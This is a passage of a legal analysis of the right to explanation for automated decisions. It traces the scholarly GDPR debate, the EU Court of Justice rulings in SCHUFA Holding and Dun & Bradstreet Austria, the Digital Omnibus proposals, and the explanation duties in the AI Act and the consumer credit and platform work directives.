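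Wachter and colleagues reviewed how countries had applied these rules. In France and the United Kingdom, controllers had to reveal which factors they took into account but not the exact weight of each. The Austrian data protection commission suggested in 2007 that people might be able to learn the weights too, depending on the trade secrets in each case. Germany added a separate right to be told the main reasons for an unfavourable automated decision. But in 2014 its Federal Court of Justice ruled that the credit agency SCHUFA could keep its scoring formula secret, including the weights and the groups it compared people with.

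Under the German ruling, the bank with the three-factor loan formula would have to reveal that it used income, debt and length of residence, but could withhold the weight it gave each. An applicant could correct a wrong address but could not work out why the bank had refused the loan.

The European Commission's first draft of the GDPR, in 2012, contained no right to explanation. In 2013 the European Parliament proposed to put one into a binding article, which would have covered decisions based "solely or predominantly" on automated processing. The Council, which represents the member states' governments, suggested in 2014 moving the right to a recital. The final text put it in a recital and left out "predominantly". Wachter and colleagues conclude that the legislators chose not to make the right binding.

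In *Meaningful information and the right to explanation* (2017), Selbst and Powles find this history inconclusive. Negotiators reject many amendments, and a failure to agree on new wording does not show what the existing wording means. The negotiators may also have thought that Articles 12 to 15 already provided for explanation. The history is fairly good evidence that the legislators did not want an explicit right in Article 22, but it is weaker evidence about Article 15, because the Parliament's amendment concerned a different article.

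The drafts also raise doubt about which decision recital 71 covers. In the Parliament's version, "such an assessment" clearly meant an assessment by a human. Goodman and Flaxman inserted the word "algorithmic" before "assessment" when they quoted the recital in the first version of their paper. The final wording fits either reading. If it kept the Parliament's meaning, the recital covers the decision that the bank's employee reaches on review, which the employee could explain without explaining the model.

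### The case for a right, and the reply

Goodman and Flaxman stressed how much the GDPR differed from the directive. It applied directly in every member state, carried much larger fines and reached companies outside the EU. The first version of Goodman and Flaxman's paper relied on recital 71, according to Selbst and Powles. The later version relied on the information duties in Articles 13 and 14, presumably because recitals are not binding. It also made a more cautious claim. Techdirt's *Activists Cheer On EU's 'Right To An Explanation' For Algorithmic Decisions* quoted the abstract in 2016 as stating that the law "will also create" the right, and the later version added "effectively".

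Goodman and Flaxman argued that people need explanations partly because discrimination can arise without anyone intending it. They simulated a lender that approves applicants only when it is confident that their chance of repaying is above 90%. Every simulated person had a 95% chance of repaying, whatever their race. The lender accepted all the white applicants, but when non-white people made up less than 30% of the population, it rejected all of them. It had fewer records of non-white borrowers, so its estimates for them were less certain. Deleting data that correlate with race would not fix this problem, and can make a model nearly useless.

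Goodman and Flaxman concluded that an adequate explanation must at least describe how the input features relate to the predictions. It should let someone find out, for instance, whether the model is less likely to recommend a loan for a minority applicant. This is a good argument for a right to explanation, but it does not show that the legislators created one.

Wachter and colleagues first distinguished explanations of *system functionality* from explanations of a *specific decision*, which is close to the distinction between global and local explanations. They also distinguished explanations given before a decision from those given after it. A controller can explain only the system before a decision, because there is no result yet, but can explain both the system and the decision afterwards. The press had announced a right to the reasons for a specific decision after it was made, and Wachter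 and colleagues looked for this right in three places.

Article 22(3) lists safeguards that apply after a decision, but explanation is not among them. Articles 13 and 14 require information about the logic of automated decisions, but the controller must normally provide it when it collects the data, before any decision exists. Wachter and colleagues add that it would be unfair to fine controllers for neglecting a duty that no article clearly imposes.

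Article 15 was harder to dismiss, because a person can ask for access at any time, including after a refusal. Wachter and colleagues pointed out that Article 15(1)(h) repeats the wording of Articles 13 and 14 and refers to future consequences. It would be odd to ask a bank for the "envisaged" consequences of a refusal it has already issued. The German version refers to the effects the controller intends, which also suggests a general description. German law under the directive also had one rule on the "logical structure" of processing and another on the reasons for a decision. The second would have been unnecessary if the first had already covered the reasons.

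Wachter and colleagues admitted that the wording of Article 15 alone could not rule out explanations of specific decisions, and they described two plausible ways for courts to establish the right later. Judges might hold that people cannot contest a decision they do not understand, or they might read "logic involved" broadly, which Wachter and colleagues thought less likely. They also recommended changes to the law to improve transparency. In a later paper, Wachter and colleagues maintained that the GDPR contains no binding right to explanation and proposed counterfactual explanations that would not require one.

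### A right based on the binding articles

Selbst and Powles thought both earlier papers had neglected the most important words in the law. Articles 13 to 15 entitle people to "meaningful information about the logic involved", and Selbst and Powles call this a right to explanation, whether or not the GDPR uses the phrase. The information has to be meaningful to the data subject, who is probably not a technical expert. Their practical test is whether the information lets the person do something, such as contest the decision. At a minimum, the person should be able to judge whether they have grounds for a discrimination claim.

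They prefer this test to one based on autonomy, the idea that people should not be at the mercy of decisions they cannot understand. They think autonomy is important but gives a court little help in deciding how much a bank must disclose. Such a vague interest could also lose to a concrete one such as trade secrecy. They do not want the law to prescribe one kind of explanation, such as a list of the main factors, because that could exclude complex models that a controller can explain usefully in another way. The translations support some flexibility. The French and Dutch words for "meaningful" mean roughly "useful", while the German word is closer to "informative".

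Selbst and Powles also dispute the two distinctions. A trained model is generally deterministic (the same inputs always produce the same output), so anyone with a complete description of the system and the applicant's data can also determine the individual result. If the bank publishes its three-factor formula and the pass mark, an applicant can work out before applying whether the bank will refuse, and why.

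This argument works for a simple model that the bank discloses in full, as Wachter and colleagues had acknowledged. It is less convincing for an opaque model, because the bank will normally offer only a partial description, such as the average importance of each feature. That description may be adequate for a typical applicant but useless to an unusual one. Selbst and Powles reply that the right belongs to each individual, so information that is useless to an applicant is not meaningful information for that applicant. Their argument then depends more on the word "meaningful" than on the fact that models are deterministic.

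The directive had required "knowledge of the logic involved", without the word "meaningful". Selbst and Powles take the new wording as a sign that the legislators wanted to strengthen the right, especially as the GDPR also added rights to human intervention and to contest a decision. Wachter and colleagues take the references to the "existence" and "envisaged consequences" of automated decisions as a sign that the right was narrowed. Selbst and Powles's reading is more convincing, since the GDPR otherwise gave people more control over automated decisions, but it leaves open how much detail a bank must give.

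Trade secret protection could determine whether applicants can, in practice, work out their own results from a description of a scoring system. Wachter and colleagues expected courts to keep protecting scoring formulas, as earlier rulings had. They cited recital 63, which protects trade secrets but does not allow a controller to refuse all information. Selbst and Powles object that those rulings interpreted a law no longer in force, and that it is inconsistent to rely so heavily on recital 63 and so little on recital 71. If courts do protect the weights in a formula, however, applicants can't calculate their results from a description of the system. Explaining the system would then differ from explaining a particular decision, a distinction that Selbst and Powles rejected.

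The dispute was partly about terminology. Wachter and colleagues described their "right to be informed" as a limited right to an explanation of how the system functions, so both sides agreed that controllers owe some explanation. Selbst and Powles still thought the title of the earlier paper was dangerous, because the first company to face a lawsuit would cite it as proof that no right exists.

In *Why a Right to Legibility of Automated Decision-Making Exists* (2017), Malgieri and Comandé emphasise whether people can understand the information they receive. Algorithms are often unknown and unintelligible to the people they affect, and machine-learning systems may be unintelligible even to the controller. If unintelligibility is the problem, a bank does not solve it by disclosing the weights of a neural network.

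### How much "solely" excludes

Even a strong right to explanation would be of little use if it covered few decisions. The information duties in Articles 13 to 15 apply "at least" to the decisions that Article 22 covers, and a controller may not have to explain the logic behind any others. Suppose a bank employee approves every refusal the model recommends without looking at the file. Wachter and colleagues warned that even such nominal involvement might mean the decision was no longer based "solely" on automated processing, as Article 22 requires.

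Earlier practice gave reason to worry that the provisions would be read narrowly. In the SCHUFA case of 2014, the German court found no automated decision because the agency's software only prepared evidence and a human then decided. The legal scholar Mario Martini read the GDPR the same way. The legal scholar Lee Bygrave had argued that, under the earlier directive, a decision still counts as automated if nobody actively assesses the computer's result before adopting it. Selbst and Powles favour a reading like Bygrave's because the narrow reading would leave the provisions with almost no purpose.

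By deleting "predominantly", the legislators seem to have left out predominantly automated decisions, which a person considers properly but usually makes by following the model. The deletion does not settle the case of a careless employee who approves everything. That employee contributes nothing to the result, so it is reasonable to regard those decisions as solely automated.

It was also unclear whether the "right not to be subject" to automated decisions was a ban that binds controllers from the start or a right to object that people have to exercise. Under the directive, eight countries, including Germany and the Netherlands, had generally treated it as a ban, while the United Kingdom let people request that a controller make no such decision about them. If it is only a right to object, a bank can make automated decisions without meeting any of the three exceptions until someone objects.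 A right to explanation based on the safeguards in Article 22(3) would not cover those decisions, but one based on the right of access in Article 15 would.

### The official guidelines

The Article 29 Working Party, an advisory body made up of Europe's data protection authorities, addressed these questions in the *Guidelines on Automated individual decision-making and Profiling* (2017). It adopted a draft in October 2017 and a revised version in February 2018. The guidelines are not binding, but the same authorities enforce the GDPR, so a company that ignores the guidelines takes a risk.

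According to Selbst and Powles, the draft made clear that a decision counts as "solely" automated unless human oversight is more than a "token gesture" and comes from someone with the authority and competence to change the decision. An employee who approves every refusal without reading it would not meet that standard.

The draft was less consistent on explanation. It accepted that people can challenge a decision only if they "fully understand how it has been made and on what basis", which supports a right to the reasons for a specific decision. It also suggested that controllers should normally reveal the categories of data they use, where the data come from, how they build any profile of the person and how they use it in the decision. It said that the categories of data and their relevance would usually be more helpful than complex mathematics, though experts might need the mathematics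 to check a system. But another passage said Article 15 provides general oversight "rather than a right to an explanation of a particular decision", which is close to the position of Wachter and colleagues. *Clarity, Surprises, and Further Questions* (Veale and Edwards, 2017) concluded that the draft had only partly clarified the right to explanation and had perhaps added some confusion.

Kaminski (2019), in *The Right to Explanation, Explained*, reads the GDPR together with the guidelines and concludes that the regulation does include a right to explanation. Kaminski's main complaint is that the argument over individual decisions had obscured the much larger set of duties on organisations that use algorithms, which includes the right to explanation. These duties could be broader and stronger than those of the directive. On this reading, the status of recital 71 matters less, because a controller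 also has to consider how the authorities interpret the law and what else they can demand. However, guidelines from an advisory body cannot bind the Court of Justice.

### Whether the right is worth having

Edwards and Veale, in *Slave to the Algorithm* (2017), doubted that a right to explanation would help much even if it existed. They took well-known cases of harm by algorithms and asked what the GDPR would have done for the people affected. Often it would have done little, for example because the decision was not solely automated or its effects were not clearly significant enough.

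Their deeper objection is that data protection law gives rights to individuals, while algorithms typically cause harm by how they classify groups. An applicant who learns they were refused because they had lived only a short time at one address cannot tell whether the same rule excludes most recent immigrants. Answering Goodman and Flaxman's question about minority applicants also requires results for many people. An explanation of one decision may therefore not be enough to meet a test such as Selbst and Powles's, under which an explanation should allow someone to assess a discrimination claim.

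Edwards and Veale also point out that rights to information in credit and finance have not reliably brought people justice or an effective remedy. They fear a "transparency fallacy", in which people receive explanations they cannot use, much as they now consent to terms they do not read. They still see promise in explanations that focus on the part of the model around one person's case, and in methods that study a model from the outside and so avoid exposing trade secrets. Like DARPA, they expect explanations to help users understand and work with a system.

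Edwards and Veale would rather rely on other parts of the GDPR to protect the public. People can ask a controller to erase their data, or take the data to another provider. Controllers must assess the risks of some kinds of processing in advance and build privacy into their systems, and voluntary schemes can certify good practice. Edwards and Veale also want regulators and civil society groups to examine whole systems for accuracy and bias. This would be a better way to find harm to groups, but a particular applicant would still need information about their own case to learn whether the bank had used the wrong income figure. The two approaches are therefore better used together than as alternatives.

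### What was left for the courts

National judges began to apply the provisions before the EU court had interpreted them. In March 2021 the Amsterdam district court required the ride-hailing company Ola to explain the logic behind an automated decision. The court relied on Article 15, read in the light of Article 22 (Mostowy, 2022). Wachter and colleagues had thought this one of two plausible routes, but a Dutch district court could not settle the question for the rest of the EU.

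When the first cases reached the Court of Justice, it was still unclear whether "logic involved" included the reasons for a single result, how far recital 71 could support that reading, and how much a controller could withhold as a trade secret. It was also unclear whether a credit agency makes a "decision" when it only calculates a score and a bank then acts on it, an issue the Court took up in a later case involving SCHUFA. Loredan (2026), in *The Legal Architecture of Explainability by Design*, writes that the Court's 2025 judgment in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* "arguably confirmed" the right to explanation.

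## What the EU Court of Justice now requires of an explanation

The Court of Justice settled much of this dispute in two judgments about credit scores. In December 2023, it decided in *SCHUFA Holding* (case C-634/21) when a credit agency's score counts as an automated decision. In February 2025, it decided in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (case C-203/22) what the agency then has to explain. National courts had referred both cases to ask how to interpret the GDPR, and the Court's answers bind them.

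### When a score counts as a decision

If a credit agency calculates a score and a bank then refuses the loan, the applicant may get reasons from neither. The agency can reply that it did not make the decision, and the bank may know only the score. Germany's Federal Court of Justice accepted the agency's argument in 2014.

Under the EU Court of Justice's ruling in *SCHUFA Holding*, an agency itself takes an automated decision when it calculates the probability that a person will meet payment commitments and someone else "draws strongly" on that probability to start, carry out or end a contract with the person (Richard de la Tour, 2024). Richard de la Tour restated this rule as Advocate General in the later case *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, where his role was to give the Court an opinion before the judges ruled.

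Suppose an agency runs the three-factor loan formula and the bank refuses everyone who scores below 40. The agency, which knows the formula, has then made a decision about the applicant who scored 29 and has to explain it. The rule is harder to apply when a bank employee weighs the score against a payslip and ten years of banking history. The phrase "draws strongly" sets no threshold, so national courts have to judge how far the score determined the outcome.

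### A phone contract for €10 a month

The second case began when an Austrian mobile phone operator refused a €10-a-month contract to a customer known in the court papers as CK. The credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria (D&B) had used an automated assessment to rate CK as not creditworthy. *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (Court of Justice of the European Union, 2025) recounts the long dispute that followed.

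CK went to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered D&B to disclose meaningful information about the logic of the assessment. D&B challenged the order in court, arguing that a trade secret excused it from giving her more than it already had, which included a score and a statement that it had given certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting". In October 2019 the Federal Administrative Court found that CK could not understand from this how D&B had arrived at her score. It held that D&B had broken the GDPR by failing to provide the information or, at the very least, to give adequate reasons for withholding it.

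That decision became final, but D&B provided no further information. The City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the decision, rejected CK's application because it thought D&B had already done enough. CK then challenged the refusal before the Vienna Administrative Court, which had to work out exactly what D&B should tell her.

The Vienna court saw clear signs that D&B's account was false. The score D&B showed CK indicated very good credit standing, but her actual profile rated her as unable to pay even €10 a month. The explanation was short and easy to read, but it seemed to describe a different calculation from the one used to deny her the contract.

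The Vienna court appointed an expert to say what D&B had to disclose at a minimum. The expert listed:

- the personal data that D&B had turned into factors, such as CK's date of birth, address and sex
- the mathematical formula behind the score
- the value that D&B had assigned to CK for each factor
- the intervals within which different data receive the same value, as when everyone in one age band gets the same points

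The expert also wanted D&B to list scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after CK's, so that she could check these details. According to Richard de la Tour, the expert asked for at least 25 comparable cases, without anonymisation. The expert argued that CK could understand her profile only with the formula and the rules for assigning values, and could not challenge the decision without understanding it. The Vienna court added that if people cannot verify what a controller tells them, the controller can tell them anything, and the right of access becomes useless.

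This list conflicted with two other interests. The comparison cases contained other people's personal data, and the Austrian Supreme Court regarded profiling algorithms as trade secrets. In February 2022 the Vienna court asked the Court of Justice how much of the list CK could claim. The Court of Justice paused the case until it had decided *SCHUFA Holding*, then asked the Vienna court whether that judgment had answered its questions. The Vienna court replied that it had not.

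### How the Court reached a right to explanation

The Court of Justice started with the words "meaningful information about the logic involved" in Article 15(1)(h). Depending on the language version, "meaningful" suggests that the information is useful, relevant, important or easy to understand. The Court treated these meanings as complementary (paragraphs 40 and 41), so information that is understandable but useless would not be enough. Where the English version says "logic", the Czech version uses a word for procedure and the Polish version a word for principles. The Court used both words in its ruling.

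The Court's more important argument was that, when a decision is solely automated, the main purpose of giving people this information is to let them use their rights under Article 22(3) to express a view and contest the decision (paragraph 55). People who cannot understand the reasons for a decision cannot make full use of those rights (paragraph 56). Under recital 71, a person affected by such a decision must be able to obtain an explanation of it. The Court concluded that Article 15(1)(h) grants "a genuine right to an explanation" of both how the mechanism works and the result it produced (paragraph 57).

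With these words the Court rejected the view that controllers owe only a general description of their systems. The ruling does not make recital 71 binding, because the right comes from Article 15 and the recital only helps to interpret it. The Court relied on the need to contest decisions and on a broad reading of "logic", the two routes that Wachter and colleagues had foreseen.

The controller must explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data to reach the result (paragraph 58). The explanation must be concise, intelligible and easily accessible. Neither a complex mathematical formula by itself nor a detailed description of every step meets this requirement (paragraph 59). The Court drew on the data protection authorities' 2018 guidelines, which advise controllers to find simple ways to convey the rationale or criteria for a decision and do not necessarily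 require the full algorithm (paragraph 60).

A controller must explain an automated decision even when the process behind it is complex (paragraph 61). A bank that uses an opaque model, such as a neural network, cannot refuse to explain a decision on the grounds that nobody can follow the model's calculations. It must find a way to explain the result or choose a model it can explain.

The Court also said that the Vienna court "could" find it "sufficiently transparent and intelligible" to tell CK how far different personal data would have changed the result (paragraph 62). This is in substance a counterfactual explanation, though the Court did not use the term. The Court presented it as one possibility among others.

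The bank might tell the applicant assessed by the three-factor loan formula that either 5,500 more income or about 3,700 less debt would have been enough for approval. These figures don't disclose the formula, but together they show that each pound of debt counted about one and a half times as much as each pound of income. If the bank had told the applicant that it gave income and debt equal weight, the applicant could see that the figures contradict that claim. Such information might have helped CK, who had a similar claim to test, but it would also have revealed some of what D&B wanted to keep secret.

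The Court said that if D&B had failed to show CK the profile it had supplied to the phone operator, she could obtain that profile through her right of access (paragraph 64). D&B would also have to explain the difference between the actual result and the favourable one it had shown her (paragraph 65).

The Court's answers give CK less than the expert proposed:

| What the expert asked for | What the Court decided |
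|---|---|
| The personal data D&B used | CK can obtain her data under the general right of access, and the explanation must let her understand which of them D&B used |
| The formula | A complex formula is not enough by itself, and D&B need not necessarily disclose the full algorithm |
| CK's value for each factor, and the intervals | No specific ruling, but D&B must explain the procedure it actually applied |
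| Other people's scores, for comparison | If D&B believes that these contain protected data, the authority or a court decides what CK may see |

The expert wanted CK to be able to reproduce and verify the score, while the Court wanted her to understand the decision well enough to contest it. The Court's version is more useful to most people, since few could do much with a long formula and 25 sets of comparison data. But the expert's list would have made it much harder for D&B to give a false account.

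### Trade secrets

A controller that claims the logic is a trade secret must now give the allegedly protected information to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the interests on both sides and decides how much the person may see (paragraphs 74 and 76). The same applies when the information includes other people's data. A court may give the person all or part of it if they need it to exercise their rights effectively (paragraph 73).

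Austrian law had excluded access, as a rule, wherever it would compromise a business or trade secret. The Court held that the GDPR forbids such a rule, because the competing interests must be balanced case by case and a member state cannot fix the outcome in advance (paragraph 75). The ruling also weakens the 2014 German judgment that protected SCHUFA's formula, although that judgment concerned the earlier directive. An agency may still persuade a court that its weights should stay secret, but it must first show them to the court.

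If only the judge sees the details, the person loses the chance to find errors in them, a drawback the Vienna court had already identified and Richard de la Tour repeats. Under the EU's trade secrets directive, a court hearing a lawsuit about stolen secrets can restrict confidential documents to a small group, but the group must include at least one person from each side and their lawyers. The Court of Justice did not require this for explanations. It left the authority or court to decide how much to disclose in each case.

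### The test

Taken together, the two judgments require a controller that makes a solely automated decision to meet these conditions when the person asks for an explanation:

1. It explains the procedure and principles that it actually applied to the person's data to reach the result.
2. The person can tell which of their data it used.
3. The person can understand the reasons well enough to express a view and contest the decision.
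4. The explanation is concise, intelligible and easy to access.
5. The controller does not use the complexity of the system as an excuse.
6. If it wants to withhold something as a trade secret or as other people's data, it submits that material to the authority or a court.

The other conditions serve the third, which also distinguishes the Court's test from DARPA's. DARPA tested whether an explanation helped users predict a system's behaviour and work with it. An applicant can have good grounds to contest a refusal, such as a wrong income figure, even if they cannot predict any other decision by the same model.

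### How true the account has to be, and who checks it

The words "actually applied" rule out an account of some other calculation, such as the one CK seems to have received, but they don't settle how much a controller may simplify. A concise explanation of a complex model has to leave things out, and a method such as LIME goes further by replacing the model with a weighted sum. On a strict reading, a bank that provides this sum has not explained the procedure it applied, because it didn't use the sum to make its decision. A more lenient court might accept the sum if it identifies the factors that mattered most. The judgment supports both readings, since it requires an explanation to describe the actual procedure and also to be concise.

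A counterfactual partly avoids the problem. The bank can check it against the model itself by entering the higher income and seeing whether the result changes. But it may tell the applicant little about the procedure, and the Court did not explain how a counterfactual fits with its demand for the "procedure and principles".

The judgment is weakest on verification. The Vienna court asked whether information is "meaningful" only if the person can determine whether it is accurate. The Court considered this question together with two others, and its answer does not include a right to verify the explanation. It mentions only the right to check that one's personal data are correct, which comes from another part of Article 15 (paragraph 63). An applicant may therefore be unable to find out that a bank's explanation of its model is wrong, even though they can check whether the bank recorded their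 address correctly.

The authorities can do more, because Article 58 of the GDPR gives them access to all the information they need, but someone first has to give them a reason to look. Under the trade secrets procedure, a controller has to give the details to an authority or a court only when it wants to withhold something. A controller that gives a false but plausible explanation and claims no secret may therefore never have to show anyone the model. CK had grounds for suspicion because she was refused a €10 contract despite an excellent score. If D&B had shown her a mediocre score with the same claim of equal weighting, she might have believed the explanation.

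The right also remains limited to solely automated decisions, because the Court's ruling covers automated decision-making "within the meaning of Article 22(1)". *SCHUFA Holding* brings more scores within that article, but a decision still seems to fall outside it if a bank employee properly considers each file and departs from the score when there is good reason. The words "at least" in Article 15 could support a wider duty, which the Court did not need to consider. For now, an applicant may be entitled to an explanation if the bank follows the score and not if an employee gives it serious but limited weight, even when the same model contributed to both refusals.

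The Court of Justice left the Vienna court to apply the test to D&B and decide what CK would receive. The judgment came more than five years after the Federal Administrative Court had first found in her favour.

### The Digital Omnibus

In November 2025, while courts were still working out what these judgments required, the European Commission proposed changing the provisions they interpreted. Its Digital Omnibus would amend the GDPR and several other digital laws. The proposal would affect explanations by changing when controllers may automate decisions and when they may refuse a request for access.

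The Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026) reproduces the Commission's new wording for Article 22(1), under which a decision "may be based solely on automated processing" only if it meets one of the three conditions already in the article. The Commission also wanted to loosen the condition about contracts, so that a controller could treat an automated decision as necessary for a contract "regardless of whether the decision could be taken otherwise". A bank could then automate its loan decisions even if its employees were able to make them.

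EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that the proposal would turn a prohibition with exceptions into a permission with conditions. It expected automated decisions to become the default in employment, credit and access to services, with human intervention reduced to a formality. EDRi's argument is stronger where it objects to the looser contract condition. Changing "right not to be subject" to "may ... only where" would make less practical difference, because Richard de la Tour already reads the current text as a prohibition, and the new text would still forbid any automated decision that met none of the conditions.

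The Commission's proposal would have replaced only the first two paragraphs of Article 22. It would have kept the third, which contains the right to contest a decision, the main basis of the Court's reasoning in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. More people might have become entitled to explanations, because more decisions would have been solely automated.

The proposed limits on access requests threaten the right to explanation more directly, because the Court based that right on the article on access. Controllers can already refuse requests that are "manifestly unfounded or excessive", or charge a fee for them. The Commission wanted to add requests by people who abuse their rights "for purposes other than the protection of their data". Mondaq's *EU Omnibus* notes that the proposal would also have made it easier for a controller to show that a request was excessive. The controller would have needed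 only reasonable grounds to believe so, and a recital described overly broad requests as excessive too.

An applicant who suspects discrimination might want an explanation from the bank in order to sue it. Under the Commission's wording, the bank could argue that a lawsuit is not a data protection purpose and refuse to answer. The applicant would have a good reply in the Court's judgment, at least if the aim is to contest the decision, but might have to go to court just to get the explanation.

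The Council's first revised draft of the proposal, dated 20 February 2026, dropped the change to Article 22, according to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). For access requests, the draft replaced the test of "purposes other than the protection of their data" with one of "abusive intention", which the controller would have to demonstrate. Someone who wants an explanation to use in a lawsuit has a purpose beyond data protection, but not necessarily an abusive one.

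The Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), a draft mandate from June, restores part of the Commission's idea about contracts in a recital in the preamble. The recital restates the right not to be subject to automated decisions and says that a controller may automate a decision that a human could also have made. The Court relied on a recital when it interpreted Article 15, and it could use this one to interpret "necessary" more loosely. The draft also adds an example of abuse, a request made with the intention "to adversely affect a judicial procedure". A bank facing a lawsuit might try to apply this to a claimant who asks how its model works, although gathering evidence for a case is different from trying to disrupt one.

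The member states agreed their negotiating mandate on 21 October 2026 (ST 14756/26, linked in White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*). For access requests, the mandate keeps the test of abusive intention. Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026) gives the example of a person who sends many identical or very similar requests solely to harm the controller. An ordinary request for an explanation of one refusal is very different from that example.

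The Society for Computers & Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules* lists the main changes the mandate would make to the GDPR, and mentions none to automated decisions under Article 22. That is consistent with the deletion in February, though a short summary could easily omit a recital like the one in the June draft.

The mandate is not law, and the Council can begin negotiations only after the European Parliament adopts its own position, which it had not done by late October. The Paypers' *EU Council backs GDPR change on AI data use*, citing the privacy group noyb, reports that most members of the centre-right European People's Party have tended to favour looser digital rules. Centre-left members have so far wanted to keep the existing law, and far-right groups have increasingly opposed the proposals. In March, the EU's heads of government called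 for agreement on all pending omnibus packages before the end of 2026.

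## What other laws ask for when they demand reasons

If a bank employee seriously considers a loan application before refusing it, the applicant probably has no right to an explanation under the GDPR. Several other laws would give them that right. These laws also differ from the GDPR, and from each other, in who has to explain the decision and what the explanation must contain.

| Law | Who must explain | What they must explain | Does a human in the loop remove the duty? | Date of application |
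|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 15 | The controller | The procedure and principles actually applied | Yes, if the person has real influence | May 2018 |
| EU AI Act, Article 86 | The organisation using the system | The system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision | No | 2 August 2026, but without practical effect before 2 December 2027 |
| EU Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18 | The lender | The credit assessment, including the logic and risks of the automated processing and its effect on the decision | No | 20 November 2026 |
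| EU Platform Work Directive, Article 11 | The platform | The decision, with written reasons if it is serious | No | National laws due by 2 December 2026 |
| US Equal Credit Opportunity Act | The lender | The specific principal reasons for a refusal | No | 1970s |
| French decision 2018-765 DC | The public body | How the algorithm applied to the person, in detail | Yes, though a separate duty remains | June 2018 |
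| Brazil's data protection law, Article 20 | The controller | The criteria and procedures used | Yes | September 2020 |

### The AI Act's right to explanation

The AI Act is the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, and its strictest rules apply to "high-risk" systems. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) lists employment, education, migration and access to essential services among the fields these rules cover. They also cover credit scoring. Article 86 applies when an organisation makes a decision "on the basis of the output" of a high-risk system. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person affected must consider it harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights.

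According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*, the organisation then has to explain what part the system played in the decision and what the decision's "main elements" were. It does not have to explain decisions involving systems that serve as safety components of critical infrastructure, such as road traffic or the water supply.

Article 86 does not use the word "solely", so a bank cannot avoid the duty by having an employee make the final decision. But the bank could explain the system's role without knowing how the model works internally, by saying that the system produced a score and that an employee read it alongside a payslip and did not have to follow it. The phrase "main elements" is vaguer and might mean the facts that decided the case, or only a summary of the outcome.

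*Consumers’ right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), by the European consumer organisation BEUC, notes that the EU Court of Justice derived the content of the GDPR right from its purpose, and argues that Article 86 of the AI Act should be read the same way. An explanation would then have to help people recognise breaches of the Act, such as missing human oversight or poorly validated data, so that they can complain to the authorities. The method is sound, but BEUC's list goes well beyond the two things Article 86 names, and would in effect require a bank to volunteer evidence of its own violations.

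Article 86 of the AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026, although the EU postponed other parts of the Act shortly before they were due to apply. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended Article 113, which sets the dates, to postpone only Sections 1, 2 and 3 of Chapter III. Those sections will apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so it kept the Act's general starting date.

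For now, however, Article 86 has nothing to apply to, because Article 6, which determines which systems are high-risk, is in the postponed Section 1. The Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII* (2025) reproduces slides in which the European Commission told national delegations that until Article 6 applies, no system counts as high-risk and Article 86 has no practical effect. The slides describe the Commission's own proposal, which had a more flexible timetable, but the final law postpones the same sections. Someone refused a job today would have a weak case for arguing that Article 86 already applies because it refers to systems "listed in Annex III" and that list exists. The system must also be high-risk under Article 6.

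Many decisions may escape Article 86 even after December 2027. Under the amended Article 111(2), the AI Act will apply to operators of high-risk systems already on the market only if the design of those systems changes significantly. "Operators" includes organisations that use a system. On a literal reading, a bank that keeps using an unchanged model from 2026 would therefore owe no explanation under Article 86. A court might read the exemption more narrowly, because the recital on this grace period mainly concerns whether companies can go on selling existing systems without new certification. For systems intended for public authorities, both the suppliers and the authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, whether or not the design changes.

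Article 86 also doesn't apply where another EU law already provides the same right. According to a contribution published by AlgoSoc, this will probably limit its practical effect, because it "lingers in the shadow" of the GDPR. That is true of fully automated decisions, but Article 86 adds more when a recruiter or an official uses a high-risk system and still makes a real decision of their own, because the GDPR right probably doesn't cover those cases.

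### Loans and platform work in the EU

Applicants for consumer loans no longer have to wait for the AI Act, because the revised Consumer Credit Directive, Directive (EU) 2023/2225, has applied since 20 November 2026. According to Legal 500's *Consumer Credit Directive II (CCD2)* (2026), it raises the upper limit on loans covered from €75,000 to €100,000, removes the lower limit of €200, and covers some interest-free and deferred-payment arrangements that were previously excluded. Bandini (2023), in *European Union*, notes that the old directive still governs agreements concluded before 20 November 2026.

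When a creditworthiness assessment involves automated processing of personal data, the consumer has the right to a clear and comprehensible explanation of the assessment from the lender. The explanation must cover the logic and risks of the automated processing, its significance, and its effects on the decision. The consumer can also express a view and ask the lender to review the assessment and the decision. Loyens & Loeff's *Implementation decree CCD II and consultation on the commission rules* describes a Dutch draft that gives consumers these rights and requires lenders to inform them of a refusal.

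The directive closes the gap for an applicant whose file an employee has properly considered. It also makes the lender responsible for the explanation, even where *SCHUFA Holding* would make the credit agency responsible for the score. Banks that buy scores will therefore probably need enough information from the agencies to describe the logic behind them.

Górski (2026), in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law*, argues that Article 86 of the AI Act does not apply to credit scoring at all, because the directive already provides a right to explanation. The argument is largely convincing, since the "significance and effects" of automated processing, which the directive covers, are close to the system's "role", which Article 86 covers. But Article 86 stops applying only "to the extent" that another law provides the right, so a court could still apply it to elements of the decision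 unrelated to creditworthiness.

Górski also thinks that consumers need more than a technical explanation, and reads the right to explanation as covering a legal justification too. Knowing how a model reached its result is not enough to tell whether the result was justified. For example, the bank's three-factor loan formula gives points for years at the same address. To justify a decision, the bank would have to explain why it may count length of residence at all. The directive limits the assessment to relevant and accurate information on income, expenses and "other financial and economic circumstances", and it is doubtful whether length of residence is one of these.

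This interpretation of the directive goes rather far, because the text provides for an explanation of the assessment but doesn't mention defending it. Still, the technical explanation would reveal that the bank had used length of residence. The applicant could then raise the legal objection and leave the bank to answer it.

A separate EU law, the Platform Work Directive (Directive 2024/2831), covers people who find work through apps, such as drivers and couriers. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write it into national law. If a country has missed that deadline, a driver there generally can't enforce the directive directly against a private company.

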